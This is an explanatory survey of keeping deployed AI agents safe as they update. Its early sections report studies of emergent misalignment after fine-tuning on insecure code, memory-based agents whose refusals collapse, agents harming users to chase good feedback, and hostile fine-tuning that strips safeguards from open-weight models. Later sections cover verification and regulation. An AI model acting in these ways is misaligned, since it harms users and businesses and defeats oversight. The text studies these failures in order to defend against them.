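### Emergent misalignment

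Even when a model stops refusing harmful requests, a user still has to make one. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained models on code with security holes and then asked them questions that had nothing to do with code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of the answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

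The effect largely disappeared when models were trained on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. The new policy therefore depended on both the code and the context that explained why someone would write it.

One explanation for the effect is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already play. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that is common to four unrelated kinds of training data and exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing it from the weight updates left the rate at 26.6%.

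Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Larger models tended to be more severely affected (a correlation of 0.67). The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

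*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. It cites experiments that produced the effect with a rank-1 adapter, about the smallest addition to a model's weights that developers use. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since a single misalignment rate can hide different kinds of failure. The paper's new benchmark therefore tracks eight misaligned behaviours separately, reports refusals apart from them, and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless counterpart. Researchers still disagree about the cause because they have tested each explanation on a different combination of data and models.

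Even if emergent misalignment is rare, it means that an operator who fine-tunes an agent to write better code can't limit the new safety tests to coding. The adapter experiments also show that a small change in the weights can produce a broad change in behaviour, so a guarantee for one model may not extend to all models with nearly the same weights.

### Agents that change through experience

In the fine-tuning studies, someone chose the training data. Shao and colleagues instead studied agents that improve themselves from their own work, and found that the agents often became less safe even without an attacker or a harmful dataset.

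Shao and colleagues' clearest case is a coding agent whose memory changed while its weights stayed fixed. The agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code, with and without these notes.

| | Without notes | With notes | With notes marked "for reference only" |
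|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

With the notes, about a quarter of the requests ended in neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the fall in refusals overstates the new harm. Successful attacks still rose more than thirtyfold. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself undid only part of the damage.

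An agent's notes can also mislead it about what people want. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how this happens. The agent stores runs that earned good feedback and later retrieves those that resemble its current task. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was steady until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. In the preceding rounds, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

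Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models memories of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet then chose actions that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business. Without memories, no model ever did so. The researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the figures show how strongly a bad memory can steer a model, not how often agents form one.

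*MemEvoBench* (2026) tested removing memories that had already gone wrong, and attack success dropped substantially. Models also remained vulnerable when the researchers used a more realistic memory system.

Changes to other parts of an agent can change its policy too. Shao and colleagues tracked models that trained themselves on coding problems they had invented, and measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps. Safety declined gradually, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. In another test, a program searched for the workflow that solved the most coding tasks. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and picked the best. With the same underlying model, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, apparently because the selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful.

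If safety declines a little with each training step, regular checks that leave some margin have a fair chance of catching the problem in time. But a single misleading experience can change a memory-based agent between one check and the next.

New tools are worse for an operator who relies on guarantees, because they change what the agent can do as well as what it chooses to do. When Shao and colleagues let agents build tools and reuse them in a later task, an average of 65.5% of the later tasks involved an unsafe tool or an unsafe use of one. They also offered agents useful-looking software with hidden malicious code, and no model rejected more than 7.3% of it. A certificate for all policies would also stop applying if its list of actions left out the new tools.

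Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) conclude in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a certificate for the current policy doesn't cover the learner that will produce the next one. Their experiments support this for memory and workflows as well as weights.

### The worst policy that fine-tuning can reach

A developer who publishes a model's weights has no control over the updates that follow. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore advise developers to assess the range of versions that others might make, and not a single deployed system. This is a claim about many policies, but not about all of them. If F is the set of policies that a certain kind of actor could reach by fine-tuning, and C(π) measures how capable policy π is at something dangerous, the developer wants to show that

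max C(π) over all π in F

lies below a threshold. The claim concerns what the model could help somebody do, so it doesn't bound the probability of harm H.

OpenAI attempted such an estimate before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the actor as someone who has technical skill, strong training infrastructure and perhaps several million dollars for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They took this role themselves and fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

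OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with o3, an earlier model it had placed below its "High" capability threshold. On four biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it performed about as well as o3. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made little difference, and the model stayed at or below o3's level. Neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either field.

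The worst-case recursion returns the exact maximum over its class of policies, whereas Wallace and colleagues searched F for a dangerous policy, and the best one they found gives only a lower bound on the maximum. They acknowledge that they may have fallen short of it, since their datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they did no further pretraining. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour, but this holds only if the people running the simulation are at least as good at tampering as anyone who later downloads the model. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, which makes that assumption reasonable for most attackers in 2025 but weaker each year as methods improve.

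METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, notes that the class also excludes policies that better-resourced actors could produce. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the new weights, which others could then train further. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for High capability, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

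The effect of fine-tuning can depend greatly on who does it. The Chinese lab Z.ai later produced GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The training included practice at finding software vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai considered the gain serious enough to delay the weights and give selected security partners access first. As the developer, Z.ai had more to work with than the actor Wallace and colleagues imagined, but their finding that fine-tuning added little cyber capability to gpt-oss clearly does not carry over to every model.

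Developers can also try to make F smaller, much as a shield shrinks a class of policies. Training methods meant to make safeguards permanent have not achieved this so far. Casper and colleagues report that, in independent tests, even the best withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data has worked better, at least for whole fields of science. But this doesn't limit what the policy can do with material in its context, and a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant text.

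The estimate matters more for open weights because nobody can withdraw them. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues report was being downloaded over three million times a month.

### How often deployed systems change

Known update schedules in 2026 range from hours to months. Cursor's coding model Composer has a five-hour training cycle, and an agent that keeps notes may change after every task. Major releases are less frequent, but still frequent by the standards of safety assessment.

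For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. Axios reported on GLM-5.3 on 14 August. CAISI's assessment therefore applied to the newest version for just over five weeks. GLM-5.3 then changed the model's cyber capability, one of the things CAISI had measured.

The assessment also covered GLM-5.2 only as Z.ai had released it. The CAISI report warns that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, so some copies may have behaved differently even before the assessment was finished.

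Three weeks is quick for a broad assessment of a new model, but at five hours per cycle, Composer could go through about a hundred updates in that time.

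## Checking each new version

An operator whose certificate has lapsed can repeat the whole analysis, but part of the old work may still apply. In a model small enough to list its states, the engineer already has a table of the old policy's risks, h_k(s), the probability that it causes harm within k steps of state s. The same table bounds the risk of a new policy π′ if, for every safe state s and every k up to T,

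h_k(s) ≥ Σ P_π′(s′ | s) h_{k−1}(s′).

The condition already holds wherever the new policy acts as the old one did, so the engineer only has to check the states where the behaviour changed and any reachable states missing from the table.

Suppose an update cuts the maintenance agent's quick edits from 10% of steps to 5%. With ten steps left, the right-hand side is 0.0025 + 0.9975 × 0.0441, or about 0.047, which is below the old risk of 0.049. The condition also holds with fewer steps left, so the old bound covers the new version. If quick edits instead rise to 50% of steps, the right-hand side is 0.068, which exceeds the old risk. The check fails, and the engineer has to recompute the risk.

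### Reusing the bounds on each layer

A verifier that works through a neural network layer by layer computes a range for each layer that contains every value the layer can produce. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, check whether these ranges still hold after fine-tuning. For each layer, they assume that the inputs lie in the old input range and test whether the new weights keep the outputs in the old output range. If every layer passes, and the last one produces only safe outputs, the new network is safe.

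Suppose a network's output is the sum of its two hidden neurons. The old proof showed that neither neuron exceeds 1.2, so the output is at most 2.4, below a safety limit of 2.5. After fine-tuning, the neurons reach at most 1.1 and 0.95, and the output is the first plus 1.02 times the second. Both neurons are still within 1.2, so the output is at most 1.2 + 1.02 × 1.2 = 2.424, and the new network passes because this is below 2.5.

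Loose bounds are useful here because a layer's values can change somewhat in later versions without leaving their old range. If they do leave it, the engineer can compute a wider range and carry it forward until the result fits inside some later layer's old range. In the worst case it never fits, and the engineer has to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale car that steers by camera. They fine-tuned its network four times in succession, keeping the weights of the image-processing layers fixed and verifying only the layers after them. Each check took 4% to 38% of the original verification time, assuming that all its parts run at once and counting only the slowest. Their best result, 0.16%, is for an unchanged network that had to handle a wider range of inputs.

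### Carrying over the search tree

Branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into cases, instead leaves a search tree. The tree shows which neurons the verifier assumed to be on or off, and in what order, before its bounds were tight enough to settle each case. The leaves are the final cases, and together they cover every input.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) starts the new verification from the old leaves. In its worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine rounds of computing bounds, four of which only show that another split is needed. Starting from the five old leaves takes five rounds. The paper's program, IVAN, also removes splits that did little to tighten the old bounds, which reduces the total to three rounds.

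IVAN always computes fresh bounds for the new weights and uses the old tree only to decide where to split, so the new proof does not rely on the old one being correct. A poor tree slows verification but cannot make an unsafe network pass.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting from scratch on the image classifiers, which had up to 9,508 neurons, and 3.8 times as fast on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The largest gain was on a problem where the time fell from 76 seconds to under 2.

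Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, search the old leaves in a different order, starting with those most likely to contain a failure. This helps when the new version is unsafe, because the search can stop at the first failure. When the new version is safe, the method must check every leaf and is about as fast as IVAN. They also test both methods on larger changes by pruning (deleting) a growing share of the weights in two image classifiers.

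| Change to the image classifiers | Speed compared with starting afresh | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast | Ugare and colleagues |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast | Ugare and colleagues |
| Every weight shifted at random by 2% | 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast | Ugare and colleagues |
| Every weight shifted at random by 10% | Between slightly faster and 1.8 times slower | Ugare and colleagues |
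| 0.1% to 3% of weights pruned | 1.7 to 3.4 times as fast | Zhang and colleagues |
| 7% to 12% of weights pruned | 8 to 50 times slower | Zhang and colleagues |

How much a network can change before these methods stop saving time depends on the network. On two smaller classifiers, both methods still saved time after Zhang and colleagues pruned 12% of the weights. An engineer who cannot tell in advance whether the old tree will help can run a fresh verification in parallel and stop both when either finishes, which at most doubles the computation.

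### Several questions about one network

Other research with similar names reuses work across several questions about an unchanged network. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, give the example of finding how much noise an image classifier can tolerate, which requires checking it at many noise levels. Their program records conflicts, which are combinations of on and off neurons that no failing input can produce. A conflict found at one noise level also holds at any lower level, because fewer inputs are allowed there. The method was 1.35 times as fast as the usual one on this task and 1.92 times as fast on another. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses saved search trees for a similar purpose.

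When the weights change, earlier conflicts are no longer automatically valid, so a verifier has to recheck each one before relying on it. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) makes this recheck quick by first reducing each conflict to the few neurons that cause it. On rounded ACAS Xu networks, the method was 14.1 times as fast on average as a plain solver. On some small digit classifiers with 20% of their connections pruned, it was 9.2 times as fast, though far slower in three cases. The plain solver is a weak comparison, and Li and Li say the overall speed may be unsatisfactory.

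An engineer can also try to prove that the new network always makes the same choices as the old one, in which case every guarantee about those choices carries over. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues prove that the two versions agree on inputs where the network is confident. These inputs cover much more of the input space than small neighbourhoods of chosen examples. This approach suits compression, where the new version is supposed to behave like the old one, better than fine-tuning, which usually aims to change some choices.

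None of these experiments involved a language model. For agents built on one, a new version has to pass new test episodes.

### Twenty versions, one allowance for error

To show with 95% confidence that a version's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs to run 299 episodes without a failure. A version that fails exactly 1% of the time would pass this test just under 5% of the time.

That 5% applies to each version separately. Suppose the operator tests 20 successive versions and each one is just over the limit. With independent tests, the probability that at least one passes is up to

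1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

This is the worst case. A version that fails 2% of the time has only a 0.2% chance of passing, so the versions that wrongly pass are mostly close to the limit.

The simplest remedy is to divide the allowance by 20, which gives each version 0.25%. A tester then needs 597 clean episodes per version, and the probability of ever approving a version over the limit is at most 5%. The number of episodes needed per version only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance.

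An operator who doesn't know how many versions there will be can give version k an allowance of 5% divided by k(k + 1). These allowances never add up to more than 5%, however many versions follow. The first version needs 368 clean episodes, the twentieth needs 900 and the thousandth needs 1,673.

A stricter test also rejects more good versions. A version that fails once in 1,000 episodes, well within the limit, gets through 299 episodes without a failure 74% of the time, but through 597 only 55% of the time. The tester can decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but must then run 473 episodes instead of 299. Rerunning the zero-failure test after a failure, and counting only the second attempt, uses up more of the allowance.

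### Tuning against the test set

The formula (1 − p)ⁿ assumes that nobody used the test episodes to shape the policy. Suppose the developer keeps the same 299 test tasks and trains the next version until it handles all of them. That version could behave well on those tasks and badly on everything else. It would be certain to pass whatever its real failure rate, so passing would not justify the claim of 95% confidence.

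The problem can arise even if nobody trains on the tasks. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 independently trained variants, each on a fresh set of 299 tasks. If every variant has a 2% chance of failing each task, there is a 91% chance that at least one variant will pass all 299. Reporting only that variant's result would hide the other 999 attempts.

Using fresh tasks for each version avoids the first problem but can require many tasks. Reusing one hidden test set takes fewer if the developer learns only whether each version passed. Before choosing version k, the developer has seen k − 1 results, which can form at most 2^{k−1} different sequences. If the test set influences the developer in no other way, there are about a million possible candidates over 20 versions. Dividing the 5% allowance among all of them raises the requirement to 1,678 clean episodes, but the same hidden set serves for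 all 20 versions, whereas 20 fresh sets of 597 would total 11,940.

This calculation is no longer valid once the tester shows the developer which tasks the agent failed, although those details help most in fixing the agent. Developers therefore need one set of tasks for finding faults and another for deciding whether to release the agent.

### High-confidence policy improvement

Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh built this separation into a learning algorithm in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The algorithm uses one part of the logs of past behaviour to choose a promising candidate policy and the other part to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. The candidate replaces the old policy only if the bound is high enough.

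The candidate does not have to run during this test. The algorithm reweights the old policy's runs according to how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to produce them:

weight = product over all steps of π′(action | history) / π₀(action | history).

For the maintenance agent, suppose the candidate makes quick edits at 5% of steps instead of 10%. Each quick edit in an old run multiplies that run's weight by 0.5, and each read multiplies it by 0.95/0.9, so a run with one quick edit and nine reads counts as 0.81 of a run.

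The estimate becomes unreliable when the two policies differ a lot. If the candidate makes quick edits half the time, its runs will typically include about five of them. The old policy produces a run with five only about once in 670 runs, and the estimate counts each one as 165 runs. For a language-model agent, the ratios multiply over every word it writes, so old logs are rarely much use for judging a new model.

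It also matters whether the tester estimates the rate of harm or the rate of safe runs. Suppose the candidate still makes quick edits at 10% of steps but now deletes at 1%. The old logs contain no deletions, so a reweighted estimate of harm counts only the harm from quick edits, about 0.047, and the candidate appears to meet the tolerance of 0.05. A reweighted estimate of the share of runs that end safely is 0.86, which correctly implies a risk of 0.14. Behaviour missing from the logs can only lower this second estimate, so any error it causes overstates the risk.

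Safe policy improvement, a related family of methods, uses models of the environment instead of the reweighting. As Delgrange describes it, the method keeps every model that fits the data and accepts an update only if it is an improvement under all of them. If a quick edit's harm rate could be anywhere from 3% to 7%, a version that makes half as many quick edits is safer throughout that range, so the method can accept it without knowing the true rate. It would reject a version that replaced quick edits with a barely tested tool, because the tool could do more harm under some of the models.

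A guarantee that each version is safer than the last does not bound the risk if the first policy was dangerous. The guarantee is weaker still if the test allows small increases in risk. If each update can add 0.2 percentage points, 20 updates could add 4 points. Comparing every version with the same fixed risk limit prevents this buildup.

### When regulators require a new assessment

Regulators also have to decide which changes invalidate an earlier approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices settle part of this in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance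 on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA authorises the plan, the changes it covers need no new application.

For example, a plan for software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided each version meets a stated accuracy on separate test data. Using the software to look for tumours would be a new purpose and need a new submission. The guidance isn't legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes, but the plans are based on a statute that Congress passed in 2022.

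Without a plan, the FDA's approval resembles a guarantee for a single policy, although small changes do not always require a new application. A plan extends the approval to a class of policies, which includes any version that contains only the described changes and passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer must still test each version, which would be unnecessary with a proof that covered every policy in the class. But the manufacturer and the FDA agree on the tests in advance, so the manufacturer can run them without waiting for the FDA.

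The European Union's AI Act works similarly. A high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must undergo a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 25, another company that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk.

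The rule resembles a single-policy guarantee that remains valid after harmless updates. Someone must still check whether each update is harmless, and innocent-looking training data is not enough to show that an update is harmless.

For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. This is closer to a guarantee for a class of policies, but the Act does not require a mathematical proof that every version in the class is safe.

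The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently. According to guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification, and include adding to the existing technical documentation.

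This rule determines who must provide the documentation, and it resembles neither safety claim. It measures an update by computing power, which is easy to count but a poor measure of how much behaviour changes. The fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples that removed most refusals from some models would use a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. A company that puts the altered model into a high-risk system must still consider whether it has substantially modified that system.

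### Updates that arrive before the check is finished

Fast release cycles add little to the number of episodes a statistical test needs. A developer releasing a version every five hours, as with Cursor's Composer, would produce about 1,750 versions a year. If the developer divides a 5% allowance for error among them, each version needs 1,042 episodes without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%. If an episode takes ten minutes, 35 copies of the agent running in parallel can finish in five hours.

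A lower tolerance requires much more testing. For a limit of one in a million, even with the full 5% error allowance for each version, finishing the three million clean episodes in five hours would take 100,000 copies. If the developer released only one version a month, the test would still need about 700 copies running around the clock.

An agent that rewrites its notes after every task may change before anyone can test the current version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety methods for agents, lists such self-evolving systems and verification while an agent is running among the open problems. Delgrange calls training first and verifying afterwards "computationally brittle" for agents that must keep adapting. Safe policy improvement would build the check into the learning process, but the established methods need a lot of data and work mainly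 for environments small enough to list in a table. Recent theory extends the guarantees to deep neural networks, though Delgrange notes that it has not yet produced practical algorithms that use the learned model to choose actions.

The operator can instead have the agent collect new notes without using them, and test a batch each week before making it available. The version in use then stays fixed between tests, but the agent may repeat a mistake on Monday even though it wrote down the fix on Friday. If the notes must take effect immediately, the operator needs a guarantee that already covers the versions those notes could produce.

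## Keeping updates inside a certified region

An operator can prove that future versions of an agent are safe, without proving it for every conceivable policy, by limiting what an update may change. The proof then only has to cover the policies that the update process can produce. Engineers start from a verified policy and work out a certified region around it, a set of policies that all meet the same safety requirement. An update that stays inside the region needs no new proof. The limits can apply to the agent's behaviour or to its network's parameters.

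### Bounding the change in behaviour

A common measure of how much behaviour has changed is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities. If the maintenance agent raises its quick edits from 10% of steps to 12%, its reads fall from 90% to 88%, and the total variation is half of 0.02 + 0.02, or 0.02. If the total variation is at most e at every step, the risk over T steps rises by at most Te:

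H(π′, T) ≤ H(π₀, T) + Te.

This is because both policies can be run side by side with shared random numbers, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. At each step they choose differently with probability at most e, so the probability that they ever differ within T steps is at most Te. If they never differ, either both runs end in harm or neither does. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) traces additive bounds like this to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002.

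Engineers can instead cap the ratio between new and old probabilities. If no action becomes more than a times as likely at any step, then

H(π′, T) ≤ aᵀ H(π₀, T).

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses. The environment responds the same way to both policies, and each of the T actions is at most a times as likely, so the whole run is at most aᵀ times as likely. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful runs gives the bound.

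Both bounds can be calculated without the transition probabilities, using only the old policy's risk, which engineers can estimate by testing. But both bounds are loose. After the change from 10% to 12%, the agent's true risk over ten steps is 0.058. The additive bound is 0.049 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.249, and the ratio bound is 1.2¹⁰ × 0.049, or about 0.303.

The additive bound is loose because it allows the extra 2% of steps to go to the worst possible action. If the agent deleted at those steps instead of making quick edits, its risk would be 0.224, which is close to the bound. The ratio bound rules out deletion, since the old policy never deletes and any multiple of zero is zero. But it allows every action in a harmful run to become 1.2 times as likely, even though most of those actions are reads, which have become less common.

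At a tolerance of 0.05, quick edits could rise to only 10.01% of steps under the additive bound and 10.02% under the ratio bound, although the agent is safe up to about 10.2%. The ratio bound is much more useful when the old policy is very safe. With an old risk of 0.0001 and the same change in behaviour, the ratio bound is 0.0006, while the additive bound is still above 0.2.

Both bounds hold regardless of what caused the change, so they also cover an agent that rewrites its notes. To apply them, the operator would have to run the agent with and without the new notes and compare the action probabilities at each step.

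### SPoRt

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, build a training method on the ratio bound. Engineers first run an existing safe policy many times to get an upper limit on its risk. They then choose a tolerance, which determines the largest ratio they can allow:

a = (tolerance / old risk)^(1/T).

At every step, a program replaces the new policy's action probabilities with the closest ones that respect this cap. If a version of the maintenance agent would otherwise make quick edits at half of its steps, a cap of 1.2 reduces that to 12%. The bound covers any policy that acts through this program, so engineers know it before they train the new policy, and it holds during training too.

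Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 21 steps without entering a hazard. From about 10,000 runs, they put the original policy's failure rate at no more than 0.009. They then trained the robot to arrive sooner.

| Largest allowed ratio | Guaranteed limit on failures | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (original policy) | 0.009 | 14.0 |
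| 1.12 | 0.1 | 13.7 |
| 1.25 | 1 | Not given |
| 100 | None | 12.0 |

With a cap of 1.12, the robot became 2% faster and the guaranteed limit rose elevenfold. With a cap of 1.25, the guarantee was worthless. However, in 1,000 test runs at each setting, the robot failed so rarely that the tests alone supported a limit of about 0.025, even with a cap of 100. The low failure rate depended on training under the cap. When the researchers instead applied a cap of 100 to a policy trained without regard to the hazard, its average path went straight through the hazard.

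The main obstacle is the exponent T, the number of actions per task. Cloete and colleagues kept T low by having the robot make decisions a tenth as often as usual. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls per task, and its risk is 0.001 and must stay below 0.01. Then an update may not make any tool call more than 12% more likely. If the agent instead writes 10,000 words and each counts as an action, the limit falls to 0.023% per word.

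Prinster and colleagues avoid the exponent by treating a whole output as one action and choosing the cap from data. They reweight the safe policy's logged outputs to estimate the risk under each possible cap. They start with the strictest cap and loosen it, stopping before the estimate plus an allowance for the next unseen case exceeds the tolerance.

In one test, a transformer with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. A proposal counted as harmful if it broke the problem's rules. Without a cap, more than 80% of proposals soon broke them. The cap let the researchers control this rate, and moderate caps slightly improved the best sequences, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The guarantee is an average over situations, so the risk in a particular situation can be higher. The guarantee also depends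 on the agent facing the same mix of situations as before.

### Certifying a box of network parameters

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, restrict the network's parameters instead of its action probabilities. Their method, SafeAdapt, starts with a policy that is safe on one task and trains it for another, while guaranteeing that it stays safe on the first. It has three steps:

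1. **Label the unsafe actions.** Engineers write a rule that marks an action as unsafe if it could lead directly to harm, however unlikely that is. For an agent crossing a frozen lake, any move into a hole is unsafe. A program then lists every state with at least one unsafe action, together with its safe actions.
2. **Certify a box.** The program gives each parameter an interval around its current value and shows that every combination of values inside these intervals leads to a safe choice in every listed state. It makes the intervals as wide as it can.
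3. **Clip each update.** Training proceeds as usual, but whenever a parameter leaves its interval, the program moves it back to the nearest edge.

Suppose a network has only two parameters. In some state, the first parameter, currently 2, is the score of the safe action, and the second, currently 1, is the score of the unsafe action. The agent takes the action with the higher score. If each parameter may move by up to 0.4, the safe action scores at least 1.6 and the unsafe one at most 1.4, so every network in the box acts safely. If training pushes the second parameter to 1.7, the program resets it to 1.4. A box that allowed moves of 0.6 would fail the check, because the unsafe action could score higher than the safe one.

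For larger networks, the program uses interval bounds. Each listed state is a fixed input and the parameters vary, whereas in ordinary verification the parameters are fixed and the inputs vary over a region.

The program converts the scores into probabilities and requires the safe actions to have more than M/(M + 1) of the total probability, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With three safe actions, the threshold is 75%. At least one of the three must then have more than 25%, and all the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most likely action is safe. This test is smooth enough for the program to use while adjusting the intervals.

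Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed the box for classifiers in *Provably Safe Model Updates*. The proof covers every point in the box, so it holds for any training algorithm or data that produced the update. Even hostile training data cannot move the network to an uncertified point, as long as the clipping stays in place.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with ordinary training and with elastic weight consolidation, a method that penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task but does not forbid them. In the game Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal, and the second task moves the holes. The results on a 4 × 4 grid, averaged over ten repetitions, were:

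| Training for the new task | Old task: listed states with a safe choice | Old task: safe runs | Old task: goal reached | New task: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

All three methods fully solved the new task, so in this case the guarantee did not reduce performance on it. After unconstrained training, the agent still chose safely in 88% of the listed states, but its errors in the rest made 90% of its runs unsafe. An average over states is therefore a poor guide to the safety of whole runs. SafeAdapt's agent never fell into a hole on the old map, although it sometimes failed to reach the goal.

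The network in Frozen Lake receives a signal that identifies the current task, which makes it easier to learn new behaviour without losing the old. Poisoned Apple has no such signal. The agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the second task rearranges the apples. SafeAdapt again matched unconstrained training on the new task, with an average reward of 0.96, compared with 0.86 for elastic weight consolidation.

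This time, however, every run on the old task was safe under every method. The two methods without a guarantee chose safe actions in only 93% of the listed states, but their agents never reached the remaining states from the usual starting position. SafeAdapt therefore protected only against failures that could have occurred from a different starting position. It did not preserve the agent's skill on the old task, where reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unconstrained training.

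In a scaling test on larger lakes, Anisimov and colleagues kept the network the same size.

| Grid | Safe runs on the old task, unconstrained | Safe runs, elastic weight consolidation | Safe runs, SafeAdapt | New task solved, SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The other two methods solved the new task every time. On the largest grid, SafeAdapt's constraint began to reduce performance on the new task, though a bigger network or different training settings might have helped.

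### Limits of the certificate

The guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions, and the largest lake had only 64 squares. It also requires a safe action in every state. The car on the road divided into cells fails this condition because at speed 2 with one cell left, every action leads to a crash. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which would mark the acceleration that led to that state as unsafe.

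Engineers who have such labels could instead run the shield, which would leave training unrestricted. But a network inside the box is safe on the original task even without a shield.

The agent must always take its most likely action. A policy that gives a safe action a probability of 40% and two unsafe actions 30% each is safe under this rule. If it instead samples from those probabilities, as language models often do, it acts unsafely 60% of the time.

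The proof also covers only the original task, so the agent could still fall into the new map's holes during training or afterwards. Engineers could label those holes too, certify a second box once the agent is safe on the new map, and keep later updates inside both boxes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe this approach for a series of tasks, but each additional box can shrink the region in which the agent can keep learning.

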